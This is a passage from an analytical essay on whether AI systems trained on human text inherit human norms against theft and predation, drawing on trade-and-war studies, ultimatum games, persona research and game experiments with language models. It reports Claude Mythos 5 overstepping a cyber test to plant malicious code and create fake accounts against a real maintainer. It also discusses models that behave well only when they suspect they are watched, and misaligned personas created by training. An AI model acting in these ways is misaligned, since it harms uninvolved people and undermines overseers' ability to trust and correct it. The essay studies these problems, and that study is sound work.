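They first checked that fighting has these effects. After a military dispute between two countries, trade between them fell more than 35% below its normal level and took about 17 years to recover. The two countries' exports to other countries did not change significantly, and their imports from them fell by about 5% at most.

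They then estimated the yearly chance of a dispute between two countries from 1950 to 2000, using about 224,000 observations, each covering one pair of countries in one year. Disputes ranged from displays of force to full wars. They used trade figures from four years earlier, so that the dispute would be less likely to distort them, and controlled for distance, alliances, democracy, past wars and many other factors.

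For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, the average predicted chance of a dispute in 2000 was 4.46%. To see what globalisation had done, Martin and colleagues put trade back to its 1970 level in the model and left everything else alone:

| Trade set to its 1970 level | Chance of a dispute in 2000 |
|---|---|
| None | 4.46% |
| Trade between the two countries | 4.81% |
| Trade with the rest of the world | 3.41% |
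| Both | 3.67% |

Growing trade between neighbours had made them less likely to have a dispute, but their growing trade with everyone else had more than outweighed this effect. Overall, thirty years of globalisation raised the chance of a dispute between near neighbours by about a fifth. It made almost no difference for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart.

The finding that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely is less secure than the finding that their trade with others makes it more likely. When Martin and colleagues compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, the first effect disappeared and the second remained. They attribute the disappearance to poor trade data for countries that have fought, which is plausible but hard to check.

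This is a difficulty for Barnett's explanation of the present peace, because easier long-distance trade lets a country do without its neighbour. It would also let an AI that traded mostly with other AIs do without a particular town. Martin and colleagues assume that leaders rationally weigh gains and losses, so their findings bear on the incentive argument but leave open whether trade makes people gentler.

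### Fair offers in fifteen societies

The best evidence on manners comes from the ultimatum game. Experimenters had mostly run it with university students, who tend to offer 40% to 50% of the money. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and a large team took the game to fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, nomadic herders and slash-and-burn farmers. Each pair played once, anonymously, for a sum usually worth at least a day's wages.

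*Overview and Synthesis* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2004) compares the results from all the field sites. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga, farmers in the Peruvian Amazon, to 58% among the Lamalera, whale hunters in Indonesia. The Machiguenga accepted nearly every low offer they received. The Au and the Gnau of New Guinea often rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because a large gift there puts the receiver in the giver's debt.

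*Economic man in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich and colleagues, 2005) reports that none of the societies studied played economic games as the textbook model of self-interest predicts. People were more generous in societies where they bought and sold more and where everyday life rewarded cooperation more. Differences between individuals explained much less. People who were richer or better educated than their neighbours did not consistently play differently from them, which is what we would expect if people learn a shared norm from their community.

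With only fifteen societies, it is hard to tell whether markets teach people to be fair to strangers or grow more easily where people already are. The most generous players, the Lamalera, can catch a whale only as a crew, and they divide the meat by detailed rules, so markets are not the only way to learn to share.

Henrich doesn't think the people who made low offers were selfish. He calls the norms that support markets unnatural because they require people to be fair to strangers over small sums of money, while in most small-scale societies people owe their generosity to family and friends. A Machiguenga man who keeps most of the money has more to share at home. He adds that market norms easily give way to nepotism and corruption because the older loyalties remain.

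This is fairly good news for the inheritance argument, because if people learn fair dealing with strangers, an AI might learn it too. Most of the text that AIs train on comes from market societies, where offers are high. But learned norms can change when the learner's surroundings change, and an AI's surroundings change a great deal after pretraining.

### When the other side is weak

Everyone who received an offer in these experiments could reject it. People whom stronger powers conquered or enslaved usually lacked that option, and historically they fared much worse.

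Mann argues that most aggressive wars are irrational, since those who start them lose about as often as they win. He makes an exception for great powers that attack small ones. In one count he cites of wars from 1816 to 1965, major powers that attacked minor powers won 17 of 18 wars, while those that attacked other major powers won 3 and lost 5. He writes that conquests of much weaker indigenous peoples brought massive benefits to a few conquerors, and massacres and sometimes genocide to the conquered. The count includes only wars that took place, so it doesn't show how often strong states left weak ones alone. But it suggests that strong states that held back had some reason other than fear of losing.

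In these cases, trade often went along with force and did not replace it. The Durants write that Rome conquered and exploited the Mediterranean world, and that the commerce that followed enriched its upper middle class while captives worked the great estates. In the data of Martin and colleagues, pairs of countries that once had a colonial relationship trade 1.3 to 3 times as much as otherwise similar pairs, depending on the method. Their odds of a military dispute are also about 40% higher, although the evidence for this is weak.

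The Dutch East India Company's conquest of the Banda Islands shows how closely trade and force could be connected. In the early seventeenth century, these islands in what is now Indonesia were the world's only source of nutmeg. The company had local leaders sign contracts to sell only to it, but the islanders kept selling to others. In 1621 the company invaded and killed, enslaved or drove out most of the roughly 15,000 inhabitants. It then gave the nutmeg groves to Dutch planters, who worked them with slaves. The company used the broken contracts to justify the attack, so in this case a norm of keeping agreements helped to excuse predation.

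The Atlantic slave trade carried more than 12 million Africans into slavery. Merchants bought most of these captives, relying on credit, insurance and enforceable contracts. Buyers and sellers could deal honestly with each other because their norms of exchange did not protect the people they traded. A count of wars would miss most of this harm, since plantations operated in peacetime.

A norm sometimes fails even when it covers the weaker party. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that recognised the Black Hills as part of a Sioux reservation. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. The gold had raised the value of taking the land by more than the norm could offset. The norm still had enough force in 1980 for the Supreme Court to rule that the government owed the Sioux compensation, but they have refused the money because they want the land.

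People also sometimes give up the gains from predation for the sake of a norm, even when the victims cannot make them stop. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, when the trade was still profitable, and then paid for decades of naval patrols to suppress other countries' slave trading. Moral campaigning was a large part of the reason. However, Britain had traded slaves for well over two centuries before abolishing the trade.

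### What a model would read about all this

Language models learn from writing that overrepresents war and rarely records ordinary exchanges, such as paying rent, in the same detail. Mann notes that writers have treated war as more noteworthy than peace from the earliest inscriptions to today's mass media. James Payne (2002) gives two examples of how closely people now record violence. The Library of Congress had 51 catalogue entries on the Rwandan genocide six years after it happened, and one book lists the names and circumstances of death of all 3,637 victims of the Northern Ireland conflict since 1970.

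Commerce leaves plenty of writing too. O'Neill points out that some of the first uses of written alphabets were lists of inventories, payments and tributes, and the internet is full of advertisements and product reviews. But while a history of a war usually explains what each side wanted and why it chose to fight, a record of a sale rarely mentions that the buyer could have stolen the goods and decided not to. A model may therefore read about many honest sales and still see few examples of someone resisting the temptation to steal.

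Repetition can also make a false claim look well established. O'Neill found more than 800 works that repeat the invented figures about years of peace or similar ones. Nils Petter Gleditsch's *Myths About War and Violence* (2016) describes a similar claim, that the world has had only 292 years of peace since 3600 BC. The American writer Norman Cousins published it as an "imaginary experiment" and credited it to a Norwegian called Dr. Storhjerne, or Dr. Brainy, but writers repeated it as fact for decades. A base model is trained to predict such sentences whether or not they are true.

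Not all written norms favour trade. Someone who read only treaties, such as the treaty of 1868, would think very well of the people who signed them. But Mann adds that shared norms have included warrior virtues, as in feudal Japan and Europe, and that the Romans and Mongols saw war as the surest way to wealth and honour. People have also written at length about how to deceive an enemy, take a city or run a fraud, and a model learns from those texts too.

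Modern writing probably makes the record as a whole more favourable to Barnett. People have written far more in recent decades than in all of earlier history, and nearly all of those who now write about slavery and conquest condemn them, so a model's training data will contain many more attacks on slavery than defences of it. Most of these authors, though, had no opportunity to profit from slavery. Writing like that of the British abolitionists of 1807, who opposed a trade that still made their country money, is much rarer.

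## Does learning from human text give an AI our norms or only knowledge of them?

Slave merchants left letters and account books, and the campaigners who opposed them left pamphlets. During pretraining, a language model has to predict both. It would not do this well if it had learned only how decent people behave.

### Why prediction needs the swindler too

Suppose the training text contains many stories in which a buyer takes goods on credit. Nine in ten buyers pay, and the tenth disappears. The stories usually contain clues to whether the buyer will pay, such as a false address. On each story, the model's loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual ending.

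A model that ignores the clues about whether a buyer will pay does best by giving payment a 90% probability every time, for an average loss of 0.33 (using natural logarithms). A model that always gives payment 99.9% does worse, at 0.69, because each default adds a large penalty. A model that uses the clues and gives the correct ending 99% each time has a loss of only 0.01. Training therefore favours a model that has learned how swindlers talk, what they want and when they run over one that has only learned to predict honesty.

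*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who has to understand all of the characters in a story. Its example comes from a base model made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, where all three researchers work. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he wants it himself. The model ends the story with David giving her a lukewarm reference that spoils her chances. Writing this ending required keeping track of what each character knew and wanted, and knowledge of how someone can let a friend down without openly refusing. But the ending doesn't show that the model approves of David or would have done the same.

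Marks and colleagues call such a character a persona. Pretraining teaches a model to play many personas, so the second premise of the inheritance argument can hold only if something then selects the honest ones.

### How post-training picks a character

To turn a base model into a product, developers format its input as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's lines. Post-training then raises the probability of the lines developers prefer. According to Marks and colleagues, this mainly teaches the model what sort of character the Assistant is. Each training example is evidence about that character, because only some characters would have given that answer.

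This theory explains some odd results. Researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also began to express a desire to harm people. Someone who quietly leaves security holes in a customer's program is probably malicious in other ways, so the training had made the Assistant a more malicious character. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, training on the same code didn't have this effect, because the Assistant was only being helpful.

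Other researchers have looked for the characters inside the models. Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o that grew stronger when training had made the model malicious. The pattern is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and the researchers could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by adjusting the pattern. Also in 2025, Lu and colleagues found that base models already contain the pattern that later distinguishes the Assistant, and that it is close to the patterns for helpful, professional people.

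These findings are encouraging for Barnett. A helpful professional pays their bills, so a model that took on the whole character might do so too, even if nobody had trained it to. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter post about the theory, calls human-like behaviour the default and says the company would not know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

But training examples can distinguish two characters only if they would behave differently in them. Suppose a base model starts out 50% confident that the Assistant is an honest trader, 30% confident that it is a trader who is honest only when watched, and 20% confident that it is a swindler. It is then trained on an example in which the Assistant returns an overpayment while developers are watching. Each of the first two characters would do this 90% of the time, and the swindler 10% of the time. Bayes's rule, the standard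 formula for updating on evidence, changes the three probabilities to 61%, 36% and 3%.

A few more such examples nearly eliminate the swindler. The other two stay at five to three no matter how many examples follow, because both behave well whenever anyone is checking. Developers could tell them apart only by using situations in which the Assistant thinks nobody is looking. The arithmetic is a simplification, and Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that post-training is only this kind of updating.

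The Assistant is also an AI, and a model learns this early in post-training, so it can draw on what people have written about AIs, including the Terminator and HAL 9000. When researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a phrase about keeping its secret goal hidden, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in its post-training encouraged that goal, which is a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They also cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, who added more descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text and got a better-behaved assistant. Adding more descriptions of malign AIs had the opposite effect. An AI might therefore inherit the conduct that people have imagined for AIs, and few of those stories show AIs paying for what they use.

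One experiment suggests that much of an AI's disposition develops after pretraining. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. In one case, the model gave an 88% probability to the side that would bring the preferred task and 1% to the other side. The base model, which had only been pretrained, usually gave about even odds. Pretraining had taught the model to portray different characters, but the preference appeared only after developers had trained it to play a particular one.

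### Barnett and Byrnes on why people follow norms

Barnett's debate with Byrnes is about the more basic question of why people follow norms. Byrnes observes that people rarely work out how they could profit from deceit. He says he never considers theft at all, so he never weighs its gains against the chance of getting caught. He attributes this to a very strong innate desire to fit into one's culture, which nearly everyone shares. He thinks our economy and society depend heavily on this desire, and sees no reason to expect future powerful AIs to have it.

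Barnett argues that people seldom plan crimes because they seldom gain from them. Societies have developed laws and customs that punish crime. When people start to benefit from some form of cheating, they take it up, and his example is the rapid spread of students using ChatGPT to do their schoolwork. He expects schools to change the rules, perhaps by requiring supervised work in person, until honesty is worthwhile again.

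Barnett also thinks that our innate preferences are mostly basic and physical, such as for a room at 20°C over one at 10°C. Nobody is born respecting contracts. People adopted property rights, contract law and financial institutions by trial and error because these helped them cooperate, and only later came to care about them personally. Since these motives come from the need to coordinate and not from biology, he expects rational AIs to adopt similar ones, at least when their problems and situations resemble ours.

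Byrnes replies that this treats culture and instinct as competing explanations when both play a part. Culture determines what the norms are, but the drive to follow them is innate. Most people care a great deal about how they look to the people they respect, although to them it feels like doing what is right. In Barnett's example, a child grows up among people who condemn lending at interest. On Byrnes's view, she comes to share their opinion because she already wants their approval. Without that desire, she would learn only that they condemn such lending.

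He also doubts that crime benefits the criminal as rarely as Barnett thinks. He thinks anyone who spent months looking for ways to profit from dishonesty, as seriously as people study economics, would find some that carried almost no risk. He says a scientist he knew, and considered a sociopath and a pathological liar, became head of research at a major university.

Byrnes estimates that roughly 1% of people do not care about norms for their own sake. The other 99% shame and punish those who break the rules, even when doing so is to their own disadvantage. Suppose ten people witness a theft, and reporting it would be inconvenient for each of them and bring no benefit. If 99% of the population would report it anyway, someone almost certainly will. If only 1% would, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

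A society of AIs without the drive could pay its witnesses, but it would then need police who could not be bribed to ignore them and judges who would not sell their verdicts to the police. Byrnes thinks we should call such arrangements rules enforced by hard power, not norms. The enforcers might break these rules, or a large coalition might abandon them together because all its members would gain. Cryptocurrency designers already treat everyone as a potential thief, but he thinks this approach would be harder in a physical world, where people have vulnerable bodies and cannot see everything that happens. The courts in Salib and Goldstein's proposal would face this problem if AIs staffed them.

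Byrnes applies the point to an AI that wants paperclips. It can make more of them if it can own property, and perhaps more still if it can also release a pandemic. A person would resent a ban on owning property but think a ban on releasing pandemics reasonable, while the AI would regard both only as limits on how many paperclips it can make. Barnett answers that in the near future a pandemic would wreck the economy and provoke the surviving humans to retaliate. In the longer run, he expects humans to have so little influence that AIs would gain little by attacking them. He wants laws that leave neither side with a strong reason to harm the other.

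That answer, like most of what Barnett says in the exchange, supports the incentive argument. If any rational agent facing the same problems would arrive at property and contract, an AI could do so without learning anything from us. His example of the students is a problem for the inheritance argument. If people drop a norm once they benefit from breaking it, their own aversion to breaking it (c in the earlier dam example) must be small, and an AI that copied them perfectly would inherit a small c. Byrnes thinks c is large in humans but depends on a drive that AIs may lack. The inheritance argument holds only if human norms are strong, which Barnett's example casts doubt on, and if text passes on that strength, which Byrnes disputes.

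Scott Viteri's *Nature < Nurture for AIs* takes the idea that competence leads to cooperation further than Barnett does. Viteri imagines octopuses that invent the same kind of AI as ours. They would have needed chip factories, global supply lines and a way of agreeing on prices, all of which require cooperation on a huge scale, so he expects they would have ended up with reasonably human values. But he thinks AIs will be able to destroy people well before the slow pressure towards good values has much effect. He imagines a wiser AI regretting the "teenage years where it killed people". He also concedes that a civilisation devoted to paperclips might coordinate very well internally.

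Viteri thinks an AI's training matters more than the machinery it runs on, and hopes to raise AIs much as good parents raise children. Byrnes objects that an upbringing works only on a mind ready to respond to it. Children play with each other because they want to, but a chess program raised for ten years in a loving home would learn only about chess.

### What would favour each of them

Byrnes's drive would explain much better than incentives do why people reject a stranger's low offer in a single anonymous ultimatum game. But the Machiguenga hardly ever rejected an offer, so culture strongly affects what people are willing to punish. These results fit Byrnes's combination of an innate drive and learned rules, but they also fit a version of Barnett's view in which people who grew up with a useful norm keep enforcing it out of habit.

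Evidence that sociopaths are about as honest as anyone else wherever the law is well enforced would support Barnett's view. His view would also gain support if a population of AIs with no human training data invented property and contract for themselves. But if those AIs still stole whenever theft was safe and profitable, the result would support only the incentive argument.

Byrnes's position would gain support if models trained on human text behaved well only under supervision, or if they devised hostile plans that hardly any person in their position would think of. His position would be hard to defend if such models followed norms when nobody was watching and they stood to gain by breaking them, because they would then have learned from text something he thinks requires an innate drive. That behavior would also be the best evidence for the inheritance argument, since incentives could not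 explain it.

### Does it matter if the AI is only imitating us?

In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, another of the web pages that accompany their book, Yudkowsky and Soares give their own objection to the second premise. "An AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't thereby become drunk", they write. An AI could likewise learn to write what a kind person would write without having whatever makes the person kind. They argue that even people are not blank slates. The Soviet Union tried to produce a selfless New Soviet Man and failed because human nature persisted. They expect an AI to respond differently to lessons that work on children because it starts out with a very different nature.

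Byrnes uses hunger to show how imitating a human trait can differ from having it. A child says "I'm hungry" when she is hungry. A system that has learned only to predict people would say this where a person would be likely to. If engineers gave it a hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal because the signal would not help it predict people.

A town that sells an AI electricity from its dam might reasonably not care whether the AI has our norms or only imitates them, provided it pays. Imitating a drunk person doesn't make a model drunk, because drunkenness is a condition of the body. But some traits consist mostly of what someone does. A model that imitates a person multiplying 347 by 28, and arrives at 9,716, has multiplied the numbers. Similarly, a model that imitates an honest customer and hands over the money has paid. If it would pay every time, even when theft was worth more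 and nobody would find out, it has the disposition required by the argument that AIs would inherit our norms, whether or not it feels anything about theft.

Whether the AI keeps to our norms then depends on how reliable the imitation is. An actor playing a drunk can walk in a straight line to the exit if the theatre catches fire, and an AI playing an honest customer might likewise stop being honest when the dam becomes valuable enough. How serious this worry is depends partly on whether there is something behind the character with goals of its own. Marks and colleagues describe several views. Some people picture the model as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and has alien goals. Others think the model is more like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no goals that could lead it to drop the act. A model might also be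 somewhere in between, with a simple mechanism that switches between characters to keep users engaged, even if none of the characters has that goal.

Marks and colleagues asked a post-trained Claude model for a poem about cats, but left out the usual conversation format. The model treated the request as a line in a computer file and continued the file. They take this kind of result as evidence against a strong version of the shoggoth view, since an agent with fixed goals would presumably pursue them outside conversations too. The coin toss is slight evidence for that view, because the Assistant's preferences affected a line that belonged to the user. They don't think the evidence settles the matter, and they expect that much longer post-training would give models more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no character.

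Even if the operating-system view is right, the town still needs the character to be reliable. David was a convincing human character, but Linda would have been wrong to rely on him.

### A model that knew better

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well AI models could break into computer systems. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

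In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt did no real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

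Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation, giving the model more and more information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When asked separately, the model increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when allowed to carry on with the task, it attacked as often as before. Most of the other models tested also attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm, although the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

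An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, stopping the model in 22 of 25 runs. This further weakens the inheritance argument, because someone with a norm against harming strangers would not need the instruction. Few human contestants would have thought of attacking an outsider to win an exercise, so the incident also fits Byrnes's worry that AIs will consider actions that people do not.

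Still, unlike the confidence trickster, who knows that his victims are real, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the maintainer was simulated, and gave poor grounds for thinking so. For example, it took a file meant for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though human developers use such assistants too. All the reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. People excuse themselves in much the same way, and a model with no aversion to harming people would seem to need no excuse. In many of its attacks, though, the model did not consider possible harm to real people.

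Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make the model behave well may have worked better on direct questions than on long, difficult tasks. Training may also have favoured convenient conclusions because they helped the model finish its work. Both explanations are tentative because the researchers had little information about how Anthropic trained the model. If the first is right, asking an AI whether it would rob the town would reveal little about what it would do after months of running a business. The experiments covered only cybersecurity tasks and relied heavily on the models' own reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drove the attacks.

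Newer Claude models attacked less often, and Opus 5.5 did not attack at all. But they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, so a model that refrains from attacking only when it thinks it is being watched could have done as well as one that always refrains.

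## Do today's models bargain and cooperate as people do?

Few people have been in a situation like the hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project, so it is hard to say what a person would have done. Laboratory games make the comparison easier because economists have run them with people for decades. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gave 38 such games to 25 language models from seven developers and recorded 826,990 decisions.

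Before each move, a model was given the rules in plain words and the game's history so far. The options had neutral labels, such as J and F, which varied between games so that a model could not cooperate just because it tended to pick a particular label. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this from the start. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played against one another, against copies of themselves and against fixed strategies, such as always defecting or tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Another nine models, which were more capable and cost more to run, played only against the fixed strategies.

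The models did about equally well at coordination and at strategic reasoning, such as guessing what numbers other players will pick. They differed far more in the ten games that measure cooperation, which include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. In these games, OpenAI's small model GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

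People fall in between. They cooperate about 37% of the time in prisoner's dilemmas played only once, a figure Affonso takes from Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), which covers more than 3,500 participants across 96 studies. In public goods games, people contribute about 38% of their money on average.

This comparison is rough. The models played repeated games, in which even a selfish player has reason to cooperate early on. Mengel also found that people's cooperation depends on the payoffs, especially on how much a lone cooperator could lose and a defector could gain, so no single rate describes how often people cooperate.

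The models also faced different opponents, which matters because most of them respond to how the other player treats them. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and less than 5% of the time after its opponent had defected. In the first round, however, a model has no conduct to respond to, and there the gap between the two extremes was even wider:

| Model | All rounds | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
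|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 56.2% | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 53.7% | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 1.5% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

### The last round

A selfish player defects in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, when no punishment can follow. Among people, 10% to 20% still cooperate. Gemini 3 Pro never did. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 did so about as often.

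Affonso suggests that these Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, and that Gemini 3 Pro cooperates to build a reputation and then exploits it. The Gemini 3 models' written reasoning fits this, since they often mentioned trust and reputation up to round nine and then discussed defection in round ten.

In round nine, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated almost equally often, so their behavior up to then gave little reason to trust one more than the other. Gemini 3 Pro then stopped cooperating as soon as the incentive ended, which supports the incentive argument. If it treated the town with the dam the same way, it would pay for its electricity every month except the last.

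The Claude results are better evidence for an inherited norm, since the models gave up points and could get nothing in return. But the points were worthless to them, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would behave if cheating gained it something it wanted. Affonso also cannot rule out that the Claude models failed to think through what a last round means, since Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in round ten as in round nine.

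The comparison with people is also too favourable to Claude. People in these experiments play against other people, many of whom have stopped cooperating by the end. Claude played against fixed strategies, and a strategy such as tit-for-tat still cooperates in the last round if its opponent cooperated in the round before. Gemini 3 Pro faced the same kinds of opponents as Claude, so the difference between those two is more reliable, although each played only about 60 to 70 of these games.

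### Fair offers and modest demands

In the ultimatum game, Claude models offered the other player 40% to 50% of the money. People offered 40% on average across 37 studies. OpenAI's newest models offered less than Claude did.

Affonso also used a game in which both players name the share of the money they want, and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the total. Claude models asked for between 32% and 41%. Even if both players asked for 41%, 18% of the money would go unclaimed.

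Models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not consistently ask for less in this game. When models played each other, their demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the total. The town could therefore learn little from a model's record of keeping bargains about the price it would try to get. A high rate of cooperation can also hurt outsiders, because sellers who cooperate with one another can fix prices.

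### Similar text, different conduct

Developers rarely publish exactly which text they use for pretraining, but much of it must overlap, since they all draw heavily on the public internet. If this text determined how a model treats others, models from different developers should cooperate at similar rates.

Human societies seem fairly similar in how much people cooperate with strangers. *Cross-cultural variation in cooperation* combined 1,506 studies from 70 societies, in which people decided whether to give something up to cooperate with strangers. It found very little variation between societies after allowing for differences in how researchers ran the studies, and sorting the societies into cultural groups explained none of it.

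*The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation*, however, cites a prisoner's dilemma experiment in 42 societies as clear evidence that cooperation differs between countries. In that experiment, reported in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, people favoured their compatriots to a similar degree everywhere, which is a less welcome habit for an AI to inherit. Average ultimatum game offers in Henrich's fifteen societies also varied, with a range of 32 percentage points. The gap between GPT-5 Nano and Opus 4.6 is more than twice as wide, though the games are different.

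Models also change much faster than people do. Discover's *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing* describes an analysis of 511 American experiments, in which cooperation rose from 38% in 1956 to 46% in 2017. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50% (GPT-4o Mini) to 39% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6% (GPT-5 Mini). Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% (Gemini 2.0) to 29% (Gemini 2.5) and then 57% (Gemini 3).

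These trends may not continue. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, far more than the small GPT-5 models, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 36% of the time, down from its predecessor's 56%. Developers have released newer models since, and after changes this large there is little reason to assume that the same companies still have the most cooperative ones. A business that used GPT-4o Mini to negotiate and then upgraded to GPT-5 Mini would have found that the new model negotiated very differently.

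Training on human text alone, then, does not determine how cooperative a model will be. A defender of the inheritance argument could answer that individual people differ as much as these models do. Some people nearly always cooperate, others nearly always defect, and the text includes both kinds. On this view, pretraining teaches a model to imitate all of these people, and post-training selects which one it imitates, much as Marks and colleagues describe.

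This answer saves part of the argument, because developers could still pick human norms of cooperation rather than having to invent norms. But the second premise holds only if models acquire the disposition to cooperate from the text, and GPT-5 Nano learned from the text without acquiring it. The developer's choice also matters more than a parent's, because a company can run millions of copies of the same model. As Byrnes points out, a society can cope when one person in a hundred always defects, but not when every member is a copy of the same defector.

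Some models do not behave like any ordinary kind of person. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner had defected (22% of the time) than after its partner had cooperated (14%). Affonso knows of no strategy in game theory that rewards a partner for defecting.

He thinks post-training causes most of the differences between models, mainly because a model's developer is a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or generation. That is plausible, but developers also differ in their pretraining text and in many other ways. Claude's cheaper Haiku models cooperated only about 40% of the time, so the developer doesn't explain all the differences. Comparing the same model before and after post-training is a better way to find the cause.

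### Are the models reciting a textbook?

The models may also have recognised the games. The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, often with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that Affonso used in his standard version, and relabelling the options does little to disguise it. A model that recognised the game could repeat the textbook answer without having any disposition to cooperate or defect.

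The models could all be repeating textbooks and still play differently, because textbooks contain more than one answer. They explain that defecting always scores more, which is how GPT-5 Nano played. They also explain that a rational player who has cooperated to build a reputation will defect in the last round, as Gemini 3 Pro did. And they report that tit-for-tat won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, and Opus 4.6 played much like tit-for-tat.

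Affonso planned tests that used cover stories to disguise the games, but did not run them at scale. If the models were reciting memorized answers, we could learn little from their answers in the laboratory about how they would act in a dispute over electricity.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, offer some indirect evidence. They studied how well models predict people, using 120 pairs of models, each with a base model and its post-trained version, which they call the aligned model. They showed both models a game that a person had played, up to the point where that person had to decide, for example, whether to accept an offer. They then compared the probability each model gave to accepting with what the person had done.

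The test used 10,050 decisions from repeated games: bargaining, price negotiation, buying from a seller who might be lying, and two standard games, including the prisoner's dilemma. After Shapira and colleagues set aside pairs of models that gave unusable answers or predicted poorly, the base model predicted better in 213 of the 235 remaining comparisons. It also did better when the researchers asked both models to predict what a human would do.

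The aligned models did better at the beginning of a game. In the first round of bargaining they won 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round on they lost 82 to 4. They also won 57 to 14 on a separate set of 2,416 games that people played only once.

Shapira and colleagues think aligned models predict that people will behave as they should. Developers reward answers that human raters approve of, and raters tend to approve of fairness and cooperation. Real people bluff and retaliate, but mostly after they have already interacted, which is when the aligned models' predictions start to go wrong.

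However, "how people should behave" could mean what game theory recommends or what raters would approve of. In the games played only once, the aligned models' predictions were closer than the base models' to the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means defecting, which most raters would presumably not recommend. The result shows that post-training moves models towards game theory's answers, but not that it makes them kinder. The aligned models may have been repeating textbook answers, or they may have been predicting people accurately, since people's own choices in these games were fairly close to the equilibrium. Shapira and colleagues think both explanations probably contribute.

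The study also tests only what models know about people, not how they would act. If base models judge people who have a history with each other more accurately than post-trained models do, then pretraining taught them about grudges and bluffing, and post-training made that knowledge harder to bring out. A model that acted on the picture of people it has after post-training would have inherited the norms people profess more than the ones they practise. The town might prefer that, since nearly everyone who writes about conquest today condemns it.

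### Judging people who refuse to help

Enforcing a norm requires judging who has broken it. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, tested 21 models on such judgements. In 43,200 short scenarios, one person either helped another or refused, for example when asked for money or food. Each model was told whether the person in need had a good or bad reputation, and had to label the potential helper good or bad.

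Nearly all the models agreed that helping a good person is good and refusing to help one is bad. They disagreed about refusing to help someone with a bad reputation. Some condemned any refusal, while others, usually newer or larger models, tended to excuse refusals in this case. Judgements also shifted with the gender and cultural background that the characters' names suggested, and shifted more with the setting of the story.

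Pires and colleagues simulated what these differences could lead to in a population whose members copy the most successful behaviour and judge one another by a fixed rule. When members were judged only on whether they had helped, they cooperated about 51% of the time. Excusing those who refused to help bad members raised this to about 75%, and also condemning those who did help bad members raised it to about 96%. When the rule condemned anyone who dealt with a bad member, whether they helped or refused, cooperation fell to about 24%. Most of the models' rules led to cooperation rates between 50% and 75%.

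Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to the most successful rule, which worked only when everyone shared the same opinion of each person. When people formed their own opinions, cooperation under the rule fell to almost nothing. For example, suppose Ann refuses to help Bob because she thinks he is a cheat. Carol thinks well of Bob, so she condemns Ann, and Ann's friends then condemn Carol.

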